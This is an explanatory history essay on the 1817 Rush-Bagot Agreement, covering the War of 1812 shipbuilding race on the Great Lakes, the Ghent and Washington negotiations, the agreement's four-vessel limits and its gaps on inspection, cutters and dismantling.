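# The Rush-Bagot Agreement of 1817 and naval disarmament on the Great Lakes

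## What was at stake on the Great Lakes in the War of 1812?

In the Rush-Bagot Agreement of April 1817, Britain and the United States each promised to keep no more than four small armed vessels on the Great Lakes and Lake Champlain. They made the agreement through an exchange of notes, which are matching diplomatic letters, instead of a single signed treaty. It is named after the two men who signed the letters. Charles Bagot was the British minister in Washington, and Richard Rush was running the State Department until the new Secretary of State, John Quincy Adams, returned from London. Either side could end the agreement on six months' notice, but it remains in force, with Canada now in Britain's place.

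The United States and Britain had been at war until two years before the agreement. President James Madison asked Congress to declare war in June 1812, chiefly because the Royal Navy was blockading trade with Europe and forcing sailors from American merchant ships into its service. The United States could not attack Britain itself, so its armies invaded British North America, the colonies that later became Canada. Much of the fighting took place on the lakes or within a few miles of them.

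### The waters and the shores

Lakes Superior, Michigan and Huron drain into Lake Erie, which flows over Niagara Falls into Lake Ontario and then down the St Lawrence River, past Montreal and Quebec, to the Atlantic. In 1812 no canal bypassed the falls, and rapids above Montreal closed the river to seagoing ships, so a warship on Lake Ontario could reach neither the ocean nor Lake Erie. Lake Champlain, between New York and Vermont, is not part of this chain. It drains north to the St Lawrence through a river that also has rapids. Each government therefore needed one fleet for Lake Ontario, another for the upper lakes (those above the falls, including Erie) and a third for Lake Champlain. The 1817 agreement set a separate limit for each.

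The peace treaty of 1783 had drawn the border through the middle of Lakes Ontario, Erie, Huron and Superior. The Americans held the southern shores, all of Lake Michigan and nearly all of Lake Champlain. The British held the northern shores, in the colony of Upper Canada (now southern Ontario), and the outlet of Lake Champlain, in Lower Canada (now Quebec).

Armies around the Great Lakes moved by water because they had few other ways to move. In 1812 and 1813, General William Henry Harrison had to recover the western posts. Some 200 miles of swampy forest lay between them and the American frontier settlements, and he concluded that a fleet on Lake Erie would serve better than a march. The British depended on the lakes even more. Food, powder and soldiers for Upper Canada came up the St Lawrence from Montreal and then along Lake Ontario, so whoever commanded that lake could cut off every garrison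 to the west. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *HMS St Lawrence (British Warship of the War of 1812)* notes that the Americans attacked York (now Toronto) and Fort George with impunity early in the war. General John Armstrong, later Madison's Secretary of War, argued that all of Canada's defence rested on navigable lakes and rivers, and that the side that first gained command of them would win, "miracles excepted".

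*Stability and Flexibility* (McManus, 2009), a thesis on the history of the agreement, explains that the United States wanted naval command of the lakes to control the supply routes into the Northwest and to subdue the Native nations who stood in the way of American settlers. Britain wanted it to protect a profitable trade, and because the Royal Navy was the only strong defence of a long, thinly populated frontier.

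### The building race on Lake Ontario

The two main shipyards faced each other across the eastern end of Lake Ontario. Commodore Sir James Yeo commanded the British squadron from Kingston, and Commodore Isaac Chauncey commanded the American one from Sackets Harbor, New York. They seldom fought. According to Legion Magazine, the lake was so important that neither man would risk his fleet in an all-out battle. The commander with the weaker squadron stayed in harbour until he had built a new ship, and when he came out, his opponent withdrew to harbour. The ships quickly grew larger as a result. Their sizes appear below in tons burden, an old measure of carrying capacity.

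| Ship | Side | Launched | Tons burden | Guns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe | British | April 1813 | 426 | 20 |
| Superior | American | May 1814 | 1,580 | 58 |
| Mohawk | American | June 1814 | 1,350 | 42 |
| St Lawrence | British | September 1814 | 2,304 | 102, later 112 |
| Wolfe (the second of the name) and Canada | British | never | 2,152 each | 112 each |
| New Orleans | American | never | about 3,200 | 110 |

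Chauncey described the cycle in a letter of 24 June 1814, reprinted in the Naval Historical Center's *The Naval War of 1812* (2002). He enclosed a ship-by-ship count showing that his nine vessels carried 225 guns and Yeo's eight carried 219, not counting about twenty British gunboats. Chauncey meant to sail in early July and offer battle. If Yeo refused, he would blockade Kingston until the British finished a very large ship then under construction, and after that he would have to accept a blockade himself. He had no authority to build anything to match the new ship. He advised the Navy Department to start collecting timber for the winter if it meant to keep contesting the lake.

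The large ship was HMS St Lawrence. Yeo had approval for a smaller vessel, but he enlarged her while his superiors were an ocean away. Naval Marine Archive's *HMS St Lawrence* compares her with Victory, Nelson's flagship at Trafalgar, which measured 2,142 tons and carried 100 guns. Chauncey underestimated her armament at 84 guns, but he rightly doubted British hopes of an August launch and thought she could not be ready for service before October. The yard launched her on 10 September, and she first sailed on 16 October. Although she never fired on an enemy, she gave Yeo command of the lake for the rest of the war.

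Both sides got such information from spies, deserters and men in small boats. In July a British officer on the St Lawrence, Captain Charles Owen, sent Yeo an informant's account of the gunboats being built at Sackets Harbor and asked how far he could go in paying people for more.

The ships took considerable effort to build, though no source here gives a price for each one. The Government of Canada (2015) counts at least ten built at Kingston between 1813 and 1817. Master shipbuilders came from Quebec, and hundreds of carpenters and labourers worked in the yard. The cannon were shipped across the Atlantic, and boatmen and porters then took them up the St Lawrence River. The warship St Lawrence alone needed a crew of 837, most of whom came from Quebec City. According to the Naval Marine Archive, her guns came partly at the expense of other British ships on the river and the lake.

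The same contest took place on a smaller scale on Lake Champlain, where Master Commandant Thomas Macdonough led the American squadron. Some Americans were supplying the British, and in June 1814 Macdonough's men caught four of them towing two large spars, one 85 feet long, towards the British yard at Isle aux Noix. Macdonough asked for a new brig. The Secretary of the Navy, William Jones, agreed reluctantly on 5 July, complaining that the British could add ships more easily than he could and that a squadron was of little use if the enemy's army held the shore. "I see no end to this war of Broad Axes," he wrote. The builder, Adam Brown, launched the brig, the Eagle, nineteen days after laying her keel. Macdonough then lacked sailors for her. He had already borrowed about 200 soldiers for his squadron, and the army's commander refused to lend him forty more.

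Battles did decide control of the other two lakes. On 10 September 1813, Oliver Hazard Perry's squadron captured the entire British squadron on Lake Erie and took control of the lake. On 11 September 1814, Macdonough's squadron defeated the British ships off Plattsburgh on Lake Champlain, and the British army that had invaded New York alongside them turned back to Canada.

### The demand at Ghent

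Peace talks had opened a month earlier, on 8 August 1814, at Ghent in what is now Belgium. John Quincy Adams, a son of the second president and an experienced diplomat, was one of five American commissioners. They took their instructions from James Monroe, Madison's Secretary of State, who became president in March 1817. The three British commissioners answered to Lord Castlereagh, the foreign secretary.

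On 19 August the British commissioners demanded that the United States keep no armed vessels on the lakes from Ontario to Superior, build no forts on their shores and give up the forts it had there. Britain would keep the right to have both armed vessels and forts. American merchant ships could go on trading as before. The demand did not cover Lake Champlain.

Castlereagh based his case on Britain's weakness in North America. In their note of the same day, the commissioners called Britain "the weaker Power on the North American continent", unlikely to attack and badly exposed to invasion. If both nations could arm on the lakes, the result would be "a contest for naval ascendancy in peace as well as in war". By this reasoning, one nation had to hold the lakes alone, and it should be Britain, which could not use them for conquest. In September the commissioners added that British North America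 had fewer than half a million people and the United States more than seven million, and that American naval supplies were close at hand while Britain's had to cross the Atlantic. They also accused Washington of having gone to war to annex Canada, and cited proclamations by two invading American generals as proof.

The Americans refused outright. In their answer of 24 August they asked by what rule of reciprocity they should give up a right that Britain kept. They denied that Britain had been the weaker side in actual forces and forts on that frontier, whatever the size of the two populations. They also asked what Britain would say to a proposal that it accept even equality on a frontier where it was the stronger. Peace on such terms, they wrote, would be no more than an armistice. On 9 September they argued that British strength at sea already protected Canada and made up for British weakness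 inland, because the United States could not suddenly invade Canada without exposing to the Royal Navy "a mass of American property far more valuable than Canada", namely its shipping and its Atlantic coast.

Castlereagh had reason to fear a naval contest on the lakes, since the one between Yeo and Chauncey might not end with the war. But his remedy would have removed the danger for Britain by leaving the whole American shore open to a British fleet. Monroe had made the same argument for American control. In January 1814 he wrote to the American commissioners that Britain could not share the lakes "without incurring the danger of an early renewal of the war", and he urged them to seek the cession of Upper Canada. Both governments thought that two armed fleets on shared waters would bring another war, and each proposed that the other leave the lakes.

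British officials had considered a third option. The papers for the Ghent talks include an undated draft of instructions, probably from July 1814, marked "Not used". It would have had the commissioners propose that both nations agree to dismantle their warships on all the lakes and build no more. It is unknown why Castlereagh's office set the draft aside. A month later the British delegation presented the one-sided version.

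### Money, and a treaty without a naval clause

The British soon gave up their demand for sole military possession of the lakes. According to *The Peace Negotiations at Ghent in 1814*, an article in the Canadian Historical Review, Castlereagh passed through Ghent in August and thought his own commissioners were pushing too hard. On 19 September they stated that the demand had never been essential to peace, and by the end of October they had dropped it. By then, news of Macdonough's victory had reached Europe. The British government asked the Duke of Wellington, its most successful general, about taking command in America. He replied in November that he could do little there without naval superiority on the lakes, and that the state of the war gave Britain no right to demand territory.

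Both treasuries were also in poor condition. McManus puts the war's cost at about £25 million for Britain and $158 million for the United States, but warns that the British figure is hard to separate from the cost of the simultaneous war in Europe. At the old par of $4.44 to the pound, the American cost was roughly £36 million, which was more than Britain's and fell on a smaller economy. Britain was burdened by the accumulated cost of two decades of fighting, mostly against France. The American war accounted for only a few per cent of its funded debt of more than £600 million, but taxpayers had little patience left for a distant and inconclusive campaign. Sir Edward Owen, a British naval commander on the lakes, called them "a millstone around our necks" and doubted that the colony was worth the expense.

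The American government had less debt than Britain's but fewer ways to raise money. The British blockade cut American exports from more than $61 million in 1811 to less than $7 million in 1814. The government relied largely on customs duties, so it lost much of its income as trade fell. In 1814 Congress authorised $20 million in short-term Treasury notes and $28 million in long-term stock. The total exceeded the borrowing of the previous two years combined and was five times yearly federal spending in peacetime.

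The commissioners signed the Treaty of Ghent on 24 December 1814, and the two governments exchanged ratifications in Washington on 17 February 1815. The treaty restored the 1783 border through the middle of the lakes but did not limit warships. The British had made the only formal proposal about the lakes, and the Americans had no instructions to negotiate about lake fleets. After the British withdrew their demand, neither side proposed a mutual limit. By then both delegations were dropping any issue that might delay peace, including the impressment of sailors, which had been a main cause of the war.

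The legal position on the lakes returned to what it had been in 1812, but with far larger fleets afloat. By the spring of 1815 the British had laid up St Lawrence, removing her masts and guns and roofing over her deck. Three unfinished ships were a bigger problem: Wolfe and Canada at Kingston, and New Orleans at Sackets Harbor. Their designs called for a total of 334 guns, about three-quarters of what Chauncey had counted in both squadrons the summer before. Nothing in the Treaty of Ghent stopped either government from finishing them, and Yeo's yard had built St Lawrence in less than six months.

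## Why did Britain and the United States agree to limit their lake fleets?

The two governments exchanged the notes that formed the agreement in April 1817, twenty-six months after the Treaty of Ghent was ratified. For the first year a limit looked unlikely, because Britain was adding vessels and Lord Castlereagh still thought that one nation alone should control the lakes. J. M. Callahan's *Neutrality of the American Lakes* (1898) follows the talks letter by letter through both countries' diplomatic papers.

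The idea of keeping forces away from the lakes predated the War of 1812. In May 1794 Edmund Randolph, George Washington's Secretary of State, wrote to John Jay, whom Washington had sent to London to negotiate a treaty. Randolph asked Jay to consider another term if the British would discuss commerce: "In peace no troops to be kept within a limited distance of the lakes." Callahan thought the suggestion came from Washington, but he found no record that the negotiators ever discussed it. Jay's treaty let British traders use American lakes and rivers and kept American ships out of British harbours. Callahan believed that the British then took over the lake trade and through it gained an influence over the Native nations of the Northwest that lasted until 1812.

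Randolph had written about troops, but the unused British draft of 1814 dealt with ships. It was stricter than the 1817 terms because it would have cleared the lakes of warships. Its purpose was to end "the jealousies" that shipbuilding might cause. A few weeks later, Castlereagh instead demanded the lakes for Britain alone, with the same purpose.

### Fewer ships in service, more ships in reserve

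News of the peace reached Quebec on 1 March 1815, and Sir George Prevost, the governor-in-chief, immediately ordered every public department to cut spending. Three weeks later, Sir Edward Owen took over the lake squadron from Yeo. Malcomson (2019) recounts in *Commodore Sir Edward W. C. R. Owen* that Owen had come out to fight the war but now had to wind it down. Crews were already dismantling nearly all the ships at Kingston.

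Owen also prepared for the war to resume. He wanted the dockyard to work on its two unfinished giant ships until they were ready to launch, then leave them on the stocks, the timber supports that hold a hull during construction. The dockyard commissioner had already dismissed the shipwrights working on one of them, which displeased the Admiralty in London. On Lake Erie, Owen's men raised two captured American schooners that the British had sunk to prevent their recapture. Shipwrights then built two new transports, Newash and Tecumseth, on a river near Niagara. Each had fittings for four guns, though Owen meant them to sail unarmed in peacetime. At Isle aux Noix, near Lake Champlain, he cancelled a frigate and had a dozen gunboats built instead. According to Malcomson, lack of money forced both countries to cut their forces, while continued tension required them to stay ready.

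American officials mainly saw Britain preparing to strengthen its fleet on the lakes. Adams, by then the American minister in London, reported on 29 August 1815 that the British government meant to increase its force there, and later news confirmed it. An earlier instalment of Callahan's article in The Marine Record lists British armaments on the lakes among the sources of danger in 1815, along with hostility between Native peoples and settlers on the frontier, the conduct of British officials in Canada, and the desertion of British soldiers to the American side.

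The American proposal grew partly out of those quarrels. In July 1815 Monroe, then still Secretary of State, wrote to Anthony Baker, Britain's temporary representative in Washington, about a complaint that an American officer had encouraged British soldiers to desert. In that letter he seems to have hinted at a mutual limit on lake forces. In December he wrote to Baker about a British lieutenant whom the Americans had fined for riot after he chased offenders across the border. This time Monroe said explicitly that his government wanted an arrangement on lake forces and border traffic that would "effectually prevent these evils".

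### Adams and Castlereagh

Monroe had already sent Adams his instructions on 16 November. He wrote that if each side increased its force to get ahead of the other, "vast expense will be incurred and the danger of collision augmented". Adams was to propose a limit to the British government as soon as the letter arrived. President Madison would accept a moderate number of armed vessels on each side, "and the smaller the number the more agreeable to him". He was also willing to give up all armed vessels except those that enforced customs law.

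On 25 January 1816, Adams proposed to Castlereagh that the two countries limit their naval forces on the lakes. Castlereagh liked the principle and said that any force beyond what was needed to stop smuggling was "calculated only to produce mischief". But he still held the view he took at Ghent, that the lakes should have belonged entirely to Britain, as the weaker party. They would then have been "a large and wide natural separation" between the two territories. Because the Americans were nearer the lakes, he feared that equal disarmament would give them too great an advantage if war came.

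Adams replied that the bargain favoured Britain, because it would stop the United States from building warships on the lakes until war actually began. He argued that war could not come suddenly, and that the quarrel leading up to it would give Britain enough warning to start building at the same time as the Americans.

Adams's first point was sound. Without an agreement the Americans would still be nearer, and they would also be free to build in peacetime. A limit could hurt Britain only if it would otherwise have kept a fleet on the lakes strong enough to win at the outset, and it would have had to pay for that fleet every year. His second point depended on how fast each side could build. As Macdonough's brig Eagle had shown, an American yard could launch a warship within weeks, whereas British yards on the lakes had to wait for cannon from across the Atlantic. A few weeks' warning would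 therefore have helped the Americans much more than the British, while several months would have given Britain time to respond.

Castlereagh promised to lay the proposal before his colleagues. Adams left with little hope of even a limit on the ships in active service, and felt that the ministers suspected a strategic trick. On 21 March he renewed the proposal in writing, suggesting that the two countries "mutually and equally disarm upon the American lakes". He repeated that Britain had ample security against a sudden attack on its colonies. He added that armed fleets in peacetime would cost money and be "a continual stimulus of suspicion and of ill will" between the people on the two shores, and that the tendency of such a system "must be to war and not to peace".

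The debates in Parliament that month discouraged Adams further. Ministers were defending large peacetime forces, and some cited the United States as a reason. On 30 March Adams wrote to Monroe that the government had used the prospect of a new American war to justify "enormous and unparalleled expenditure" in Canada and Nova Scotia, and that the opposition had accepted the point. Castlereagh spoke of America's growing military power. Lord Lansdowne, an opposition leader and one of the strongest advocates of cutting spending, still praised the policy of naval superiority on the lakes. Adams concluded that the speeches showed "what will be the fate of the proposal for disarming".

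One of the speeches he cited was weaker evidence than he supposed. In it, a lord of the Admiralty warned on 25 March that America's "three-deckers now sailed upon fresh water" and that it was false economy to keep the navy small. But Hansard, the printed record of parliamentary debates, shows that much of the speech defended the salaries of Admiralty clerks and surveyors, and that members laughed through a good part of it. The speaker also said that the fleet at Bermuda was Canada's great security and that he did not want another American war in his time. He was wrong about the ships, too, since the only three-decker that had ever sailed on the lakes was the British St Lawrence.

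Henry Goulburn, one of the British commissioners at Ghent, took a calmer view in a private letter that month to his former opponent Henry Clay. He wrote that both governments faced the same struggle at home to keep forces suited to a growing population and empire. He saw no cause for jealousy between the two countries as long as any increase in those forces did not go beyond what was necessary, and he assured Clay that Britain planned no hostile movement anywhere.

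### The reversal and the move to Washington

About two weeks after Adams predicted failure, Castlereagh asked to see him and said the British government was ready to meet the American proposal "so far as to avoid everything like a contention" over which side should have the stronger force on the lakes. Britain wanted no ships in service there except to carry troops occasionally.

Castlereagh seemed prepared to conclude an agreement on the spot, but Adams thought he needed further instructions. They therefore moved the negotiation to Washington, and on 23 April Castlereagh wrote to Bagot there, giving him power to act. Adams did not want to lose the benefit of an agreement in the meantime. On 15 April he had reported to Monroe his understanding that neither side would begin "new or additional force" on the lakes for the present. That understanding rested on a conversation, and they exchanged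 no notes to confirm it.

On 21 May, before the news from London reached him, Monroe wrote that he would be satisfied to keep both lake forces at their existing strength. Britain was stronger on Lake Ontario, the lake that mattered most to Canada. The United States was stronger on Erie and Huron, which in his view mattered only for its dealings with Native nations. He saw no reason for Britain to refuse.

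British searches of American vessels persuaded the Americans to ask for more. On 8 June Lewis Cass, governor of the Michigan Territory, reported that British naval officers had been boarding American vessels that passed Malden, a British post on the Detroit River, to look for deserters. The officers had taken nobody off, but Americans would still have recognised the practice from the quarrel over impressment. The State Department's acting head suggested to Madison that the officers might only have been trying to keep their own men from slipping aboard. Cass complained again in July, after an officer from the British vessel Huron, one of the captured American schooners, searched the brig Union. Cass had heard that the garrison at Malden trained cannon on the Union during the search.

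Monroe raised the Union case with Bagot on 14 August, and Adams complained to Castlereagh about similar conduct by the crew of Tecumseth on Lake Erie. Both Americans thought the officers had misunderstood British policy. Bagot had the governor general and the naval commander investigate, and in November he reported that no one at Malden had placed cannon in position. Although the incidents could have wrecked the talks, they seem to have strengthened the case for limits, partly because the British ministers responded to each complaint.

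The talks in Washington began slowly. Early in July Bagot told Monroe that he would discuss naval forces only after they had settled a dispute over fishing rights. Madison, writing on 11 July, saw no connection between the two subjects. Reports that the British were enlarging their force on Lake Erie worried him, and he wanted the buildup to stop until the talks were over. He suggested that neither side increase its armaments, that both lay up what they had, and that revenue cutters, the armed vessels that enforced customs law, be as few and small as possible, if allowed at all. He also asked whether each country policed the whole of a lake or only its own side of the border, because the answer would affect how many cutters it needed. Monroe does not seem to have put this question to Cass, who could have answered it.

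Bagot soon became more willing to talk, but he would have to refer any terms to London. Madison hoped Bagot would at least order an immediate halt to additions to the British lake fleet. Madison wrote that the United States would not need to issue matching orders because it was not adding to its own fleet.

On 2 August Monroe sent Bagot a detailed offer with nearly the same terms as the agreement of 1817. Bagot could not accept it himself, so the two men made what Monroe called a "provisional arrangement". Britain would suspend any increase in its lake forces until London answered, and the United States would keep its own forces within the same limit. The notes that Bagot and Rush exchanged in April 1817, which appear together as *Rush-Bagot Agreement*, refer to Monroe's offer as the proposal that Britain was accepting.

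Bagot also gave Monroe a list of the British vessels on each lake, which the British had drawn up on 1 September. Monroe replied on 7 November with an American list and had orders sent to prevent any increase beyond the British level. Bagot noticed that the American list gave no force for the upper lakes beyond Erie, and American officials told him that they had included it in the Erie figure. He seems to have accepted this, since Callahan found no further correspondence on the matter. Monroe sent copies of the letters in confidence to Cass, who would have to deal with any local trouble.

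London took nearly six months to reply. Without the freeze, each side would have had a reason to use that time to launch whatever ships it could before the limit took effect. The freeze committed them to little, since neither government had to destroy anything and either could start building again if the talks failed. On 31 January 1817 Castlereagh told Bagot that the Prince Regent, who ruled in place of his ill father George III, had agreed to the August offer. Monroe had become president by the time Rush and Bagot exchanged the final notes at the end of April.

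### Was Britain simply exhausted?

Historians have often attributed Britain's consent to weariness after the long wars. McManus writes that Britain had earlier rejected mutual disarmament but accepted it in 1817 because two decades of almost continuous conflict had left it militarily and financially weary. There is plenty of evidence for this, including a February 1816 petition to Parliament for relief from more than a thousand landowners and farmers in Suffolk. Hansard records their complaint that they could pay neither their taxes nor their landlords.

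The Commons had also just refused to renew the property tax, a wartime tax on income. On 25 March the City of London sent a petition praising the vote and demanding cuts in the peacetime army, which it called dangerous to liberty. According to Hansard, one member in that day's debate put the yearly charge on the national debt at £40 million, four times what it had been at the end of the American War of Independence. Another asked where the government would find £17 million for its peacetime forces. The opposition laughed when Castlereagh assured the House that ministers wanted the strictest economy.

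A limit on the lakes fits this picture well. But in the same debate, the government would not agree to cut as far as its critics wanted. The Chancellor of the Exchequer said he saw no immediate opening for further reductions and would cover the lost tax by borrowing. The navy had shrunk from more than 140,000 men in 1814 to 33,000. George Tierney, for the opposition, complained that the cost of its offices and dockyards had still risen slightly, from £528,000 in the last year of war to £532,000. A minister replied that the costs were temporary, since ships were still coming home to be paid off.

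The timing also fits the explanation poorly. Callahan notes that on 5 April Adams thought the protests against large forces had nearly died away. If Parliament had forced Castlereagh to change his mind, he should have done so at the height of the protests, but he did so several days after Adams thought they had subsided. The timing is not decisive, because the cabinet may have decided earlier and the lost revenue did not come back when the protests stopped. But in his account of the reversal, Callahan quotes no British minister on the reasons for it, so the case for exhaustion rests on the general state of the country.

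A bigger weakness of this explanation is that Britain could save money without an agreement. Owen had begun laying up ships in the spring of 1815, without any American promise in return. But if Britain stopped work on its fleet while the Americans finished theirs, it would have to give up Lake Ontario or start spending again. Monroe's offer removed that danger at no cost. Britain therefore wanted a smaller fleet to save money, but accepted a mutual limit to avoid a naval race.

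### Europe, trade and a race Britain might lose

Contemporaries had other explanations. When news of the British change reached Washington, Alexander Dallas, the Secretary of the Treasury, told Madison on 26 June 1816 that Castlereagh was probably afraid of "a new commotion in Europe". Britain would then want to avoid trouble in America. Americans had worried about Europe the year before, when Napoleon returned from exile and Madison feared that Britain and France would plunder American shipping again. But by April 1816 Napoleon had been a prisoner for months. Dallas was guessing from across the ocean, and Callahan treats his remark as one of several speculations.

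Trade was a more lasting interest. In April 1815 a speaker in the Commons called peace with America "the natural policy of this country" because Britain lived by manufacturing and commerce, according to Hansard. Friends of Fort York, a heritage group in Toronto, writes that since American independence Britain had balanced its obligations to the Canadian colonies against its growing trade with the United States. Trade helps explain why Britain wanted peace, but it does less to explain why Britain wanted fewer ships on the lakes. In 1815, the same year the two governments signed a commercial convention on terms favourable to the United States, Britain was adding vessels on Lake Erie. Many British politicians thought a strong lake fleet was the way to keep the peace that trade needed.

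The best-supported motive is doubt that Britain could win a building race on the lakes, or win one at a price it was willing to pay. Castlereagh started from British weakness in North America both in his reasoning at Ghent and in his objections to Adams in January 1816. In a Lords debate on the peace negotiations, reported in Hansard, a speaker warned that a longer war would have made the Americans a great military and naval power that could act on Britain's frontiers, as they had already done on the lakes. Callahan thought Britain probably could not have competed if both countries had kept rival fleets on the lakes in peacetime. In the last instalment of his article, he added that Parliament had long conceded as much about gunboats, but he was writing in 1897 and gave no date for the concession.

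This motive also makes the change of April 1816 less sudden. Castlereagh's commissioners at Ghent had already warned against a lasting naval contest, and in 1816 he told Adams that he wanted to avoid any contention over which side was stronger. His aim was the same on both occasions and in the unused draft. He had first tried to get the Americans to leave the lakes, but they refused. That left a race or a mutual limit, and the limit was cheaper and less likely to leave Britain behind. Shortage of money then made the limit more attractive still.

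The Americans offered to limit the fleets even though they were expected to win the race. Monroe told Adams at the start that building would be expensive and that armed crews in the same narrow waters would sooner or later clash, as the searches off Malden soon suggested. The historian Terrence Fay, quoted by McManus, argued that the agreement served to coerce Britain into removing its navy from the American interior, so that "the British dagger was gradually withdrawn". It did have that effect, which suited a country that was settling the Northwest, but "coerce" does not fit the record of 1816. In May Monroe was willing to leave British ships in command of Lake Ontario if both sides stopped building, and Britain was free to refuse and go on arming.

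As president, Monroe praised the arrangement for preventing "useless expense", as quoted by History News Network. On 21 August 1817, the Niagara Spectator gave readers on the Canadian shore much the same explanation of why the British were dismantling their ships. Its unofficial report, *Naval force on the Lakes*, wrongly described a limit of two revenue cutters with two guns each on either lake, but said both governments would save a great deal of money and avoid "many occasions of collision and jealousy".

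## What did the agreement require, and was it carried out?

The agreement's terms were stricter than those the Niagara Spectator printed. Bagot set them out on 28 April 1817 in a note telling Rush that the Prince Regent had accepted Monroe's offer of the previous August. Rush replied the next day, repeating them almost word for word. The two letters, about 700 words in total, appear in the Government of Canada's *Exchange of Notes Between the United Kingdom and the United States*.

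### Four vessels on each side

Each government could keep one naval vessel on Lake Ontario, two on the upper lakes and one on Lake Champlain. No vessel could exceed 100 tons burden, and each could carry one cannon that fired an 18-pound ball. Each side was therefore limited to four vessels totalling 400 tons. The Wolfe alone had been larger than that, and the St Lawrence was nearly six times that size.

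Both governments promised to dismantle every other armed vessel on the lakes "forthwith". They could not send the ships elsewhere because falls and rapids blocked the way out. They also promised that "no other vessels of war shall be there built or armed". This stopped the yards from finishing the giant ships under construction, and it stopped either navy from buying merchant schooners and arming them, as the Americans had done during the war.

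Either government could end the agreement without giving a reason, and the limits would lapse six months after it notified the other. Six months was slightly longer than Yeo's yard had needed to build St Lawrence. A government that received notice would have had about that long to collect timber, guns and carpenters before either side could lawfully start building a warship.

Bagot added that British officers on the lakes had orders to use the permitted vessels only in ways that would not interfere with "the proper duties of the armed vessels of the other party", and Rush promised matching orders. In both notes this passage follows the notice clause and describes orders given or promised, whereas each government "agrees" to the limits. When Monroe proclaimed the agreement a year later, he listed the duty not to interfere among its terms. The wording was also a poor fit for the trouble of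 1816, because it protected only the work of armed vessels, and British officers at Malden had been boarding American merchant vessels.

### The ships each side had declared

Both governments knew roughly what they were asking each other to give up, because they had exchanged lists of their vessels in 1816. The British list described the condition of each vessel. The American figures below come from a fuller source, a navy register of 30 September 1816 in the U.S. Congress's *American State Papers*. The table gives the main vessels, with the number of guns in brackets. Both navies had a Niagara and a Confiance.

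| Waters | British vessels | American vessels | Limit for each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Ontario | In use: Montreal (6), Star (4), Netley (none). Not ready for service: St Lawrence, Prince Regent (60), Niagara (20), Charwell (14), two ships on the stocks (74 each) | In good order: Jones (18), Lady of the Lake (1). Dismantled or decayed: Superior (44), Mohawk (32), General Pike (24), Madison (18), Jefferson (18), Sylph (16), Oneida (14). Unfinished: New Orleans and Chippewa (74 each) | One vessel, one gun |
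| Upper lakes | In use: Tecumseth and Newash (4 each); Huron, Sauk, Confiance and Surprise (1 each) | In good order: Porcupine and Ghent (1 each). Dismantled or needing repair: Lawrence (20), Niagara (18), Detroit (18), Queen Charlotte (14) | Two vessels, one gun each |
| Lake Champlain | In use: two guard boats (4 and 3). Laid up: ten gunboats. Begun: one frigate | In good or tolerable order: Confiance (32), Saratoga (22), Linnet (16), Ticonderoga (14), Eagle (12), six galleys (2 each) | One vessel, one gun |

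Britain had more working vessels to give up, with ten small armed ones that carried about thirty guns in all and were mostly used to move stores. On Lakes Ontario and Erie the Americans had little to do except withdraw the brig Jones, because Lady of the Lake, Porcupine and Ghent already had one gun each. On Lake Champlain they still had Macdonough's squadron and the ships he had captured at Plattsburgh. The register listed these vessels as sound, but Owen had heard in 1815 that the Americans would keep only the captured Linnet in service.

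The reserves were much larger. The agreement allowed four guns, but the register rated the American ships, brigs, schooners and galleys on the lakes at 513 in all.

Both governments' lists understated how many guns their fleets could carry. Each listed its huge unfinished ships as 74-gun ships, although the builders meant them to carry between 110 and 118 guns. The register also gave the Superior 44 guns and the Mohawk 32, when they had carried 58 and 42 in the war. Navies commonly rated ships below the number of guns they carried, so the low figures were probably due to habit rather than deceit.

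### What the notes left out

The agreement gave neither government the right to inspect the other's harbours, and neither had to report what it built. The governments exchanged lists once, in 1816, and the notes did not require another exchange. Each government had to check the other's compliance for itself. The notes also set no penalty for a breach. A government that discovered one could protest, give six months' notice to end the agreement, or build ships of its own and so break the agreement too.

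The agreement did not cover forts, troops or dockyards, because Monroe's offer had dealt only with vessels. Each side could also keep as many naval guns ashore as it liked. In 1815 Owen had asked for thirty-two long 24-pounders and four heavy carronades (short guns for close range) to arm the gunboats at Isle aux Noix. According to Malcomson, the guns reached Quebec that July and went straight on to the island. After 1817 Britain could keep only one 18-pounder afloat on Lake Champlain, but it did not have to remove anything from its storehouses.

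Neither note defined "dismantled". Naval officers used the word for a ship stripped of her masts, rigging and guns, not one that had been broken up. The American register of 1816 listed eight lake warships as dismantled months before the agreement, and a vessel at Philadelphia as both dismantled and in good order. A government could therefore comply with the clause and keep ships that it might later refit. This left some chance of breakout, in which one side rapidly builds up beyond the limit to gain an advantage before the other can respond. Rot reduced that chance every year, since the yards had built most of these ships hurriedly with unseasoned timber.

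The notes also omit revenue cutters, although Madison wanted to restrict them. Callahan reports that both governments came to regard cutters as separate from their navies and so outside the limit. Naval and customs roles overlapped from the start. According to Shotline Diving (2023), Chauncey ordered Lady of the Lake in early 1813 as a fast schooner to carry dispatches and watch Yeo's squadron, and after the war she enforced American revenue laws on Lake Ontario. She was also the one American warship permitted on that lake.

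The notes also do not define "upper lakes", and people later asked American departments whether the limit covered Erie, Michigan and Superior. Callahan found that officials had treated it as covering all of them, and he thought it would probably apply to the streams running into them too. The notes refer to "the waters of Lake Champlain" but simply to "Lake Ontario", perhaps because the British base for Lake Champlain, Isle aux Noix, stood in the river that drains the lake.

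### An arrangement among the treaties

Bagot and Rush treated the agreement as binding from the moment they exchanged their notes, but it was less clear that the American government could make it this way. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to consent to a treaty, and the Senate had not voted on the notes. Almost a year later, in his *Special Message* of 6 April 1818, Monroe sent senators the correspondence. He asked whether the president could enter into such an arrangement alone and, if not, requested their advice and consent.

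On 16 April 1818 the Senate approved the arrangement without a dissenting vote and recommended that the president carry it out, but it did not settle whether Monroe had needed its consent. Monroe declared the arrangement "of full force and effect" in his *Proclamation* of 28 April, a year to the day after Bagot's note. Some modern summaries therefore say it took effect in 1818, but both navies had been acting on it since the previous spring.

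Britain never gave the notes the formalities of a treaty. The Crown could make such agreements without a vote in Parliament, so the Prince Regent's consent was enough. An American collection of public treaties includes the text under the heading *Arrangement with Great Britain as to the Naval Force*, without calling it a treaty. This unclear status did no harm while both governments wanted to keep the agreement, but it left room for argument over who in Washington had the power to end the agreement.

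### The fleets after 1817

British officers had their orders before Bagot wrote his note. Rush asked for the American orders on 30 April, and on 2 May Benjamin Crowninshield, the Secretary of the Navy, sent them to the commanders at Sackets Harbor, Erie in Pennsylvania, and Whitehall on Lake Champlain. He assigned Lady of the Lake to Lake Ontario, the schooners Porcupine and Ghent to the upper lakes, and the galley Allen to Lake Champlain.

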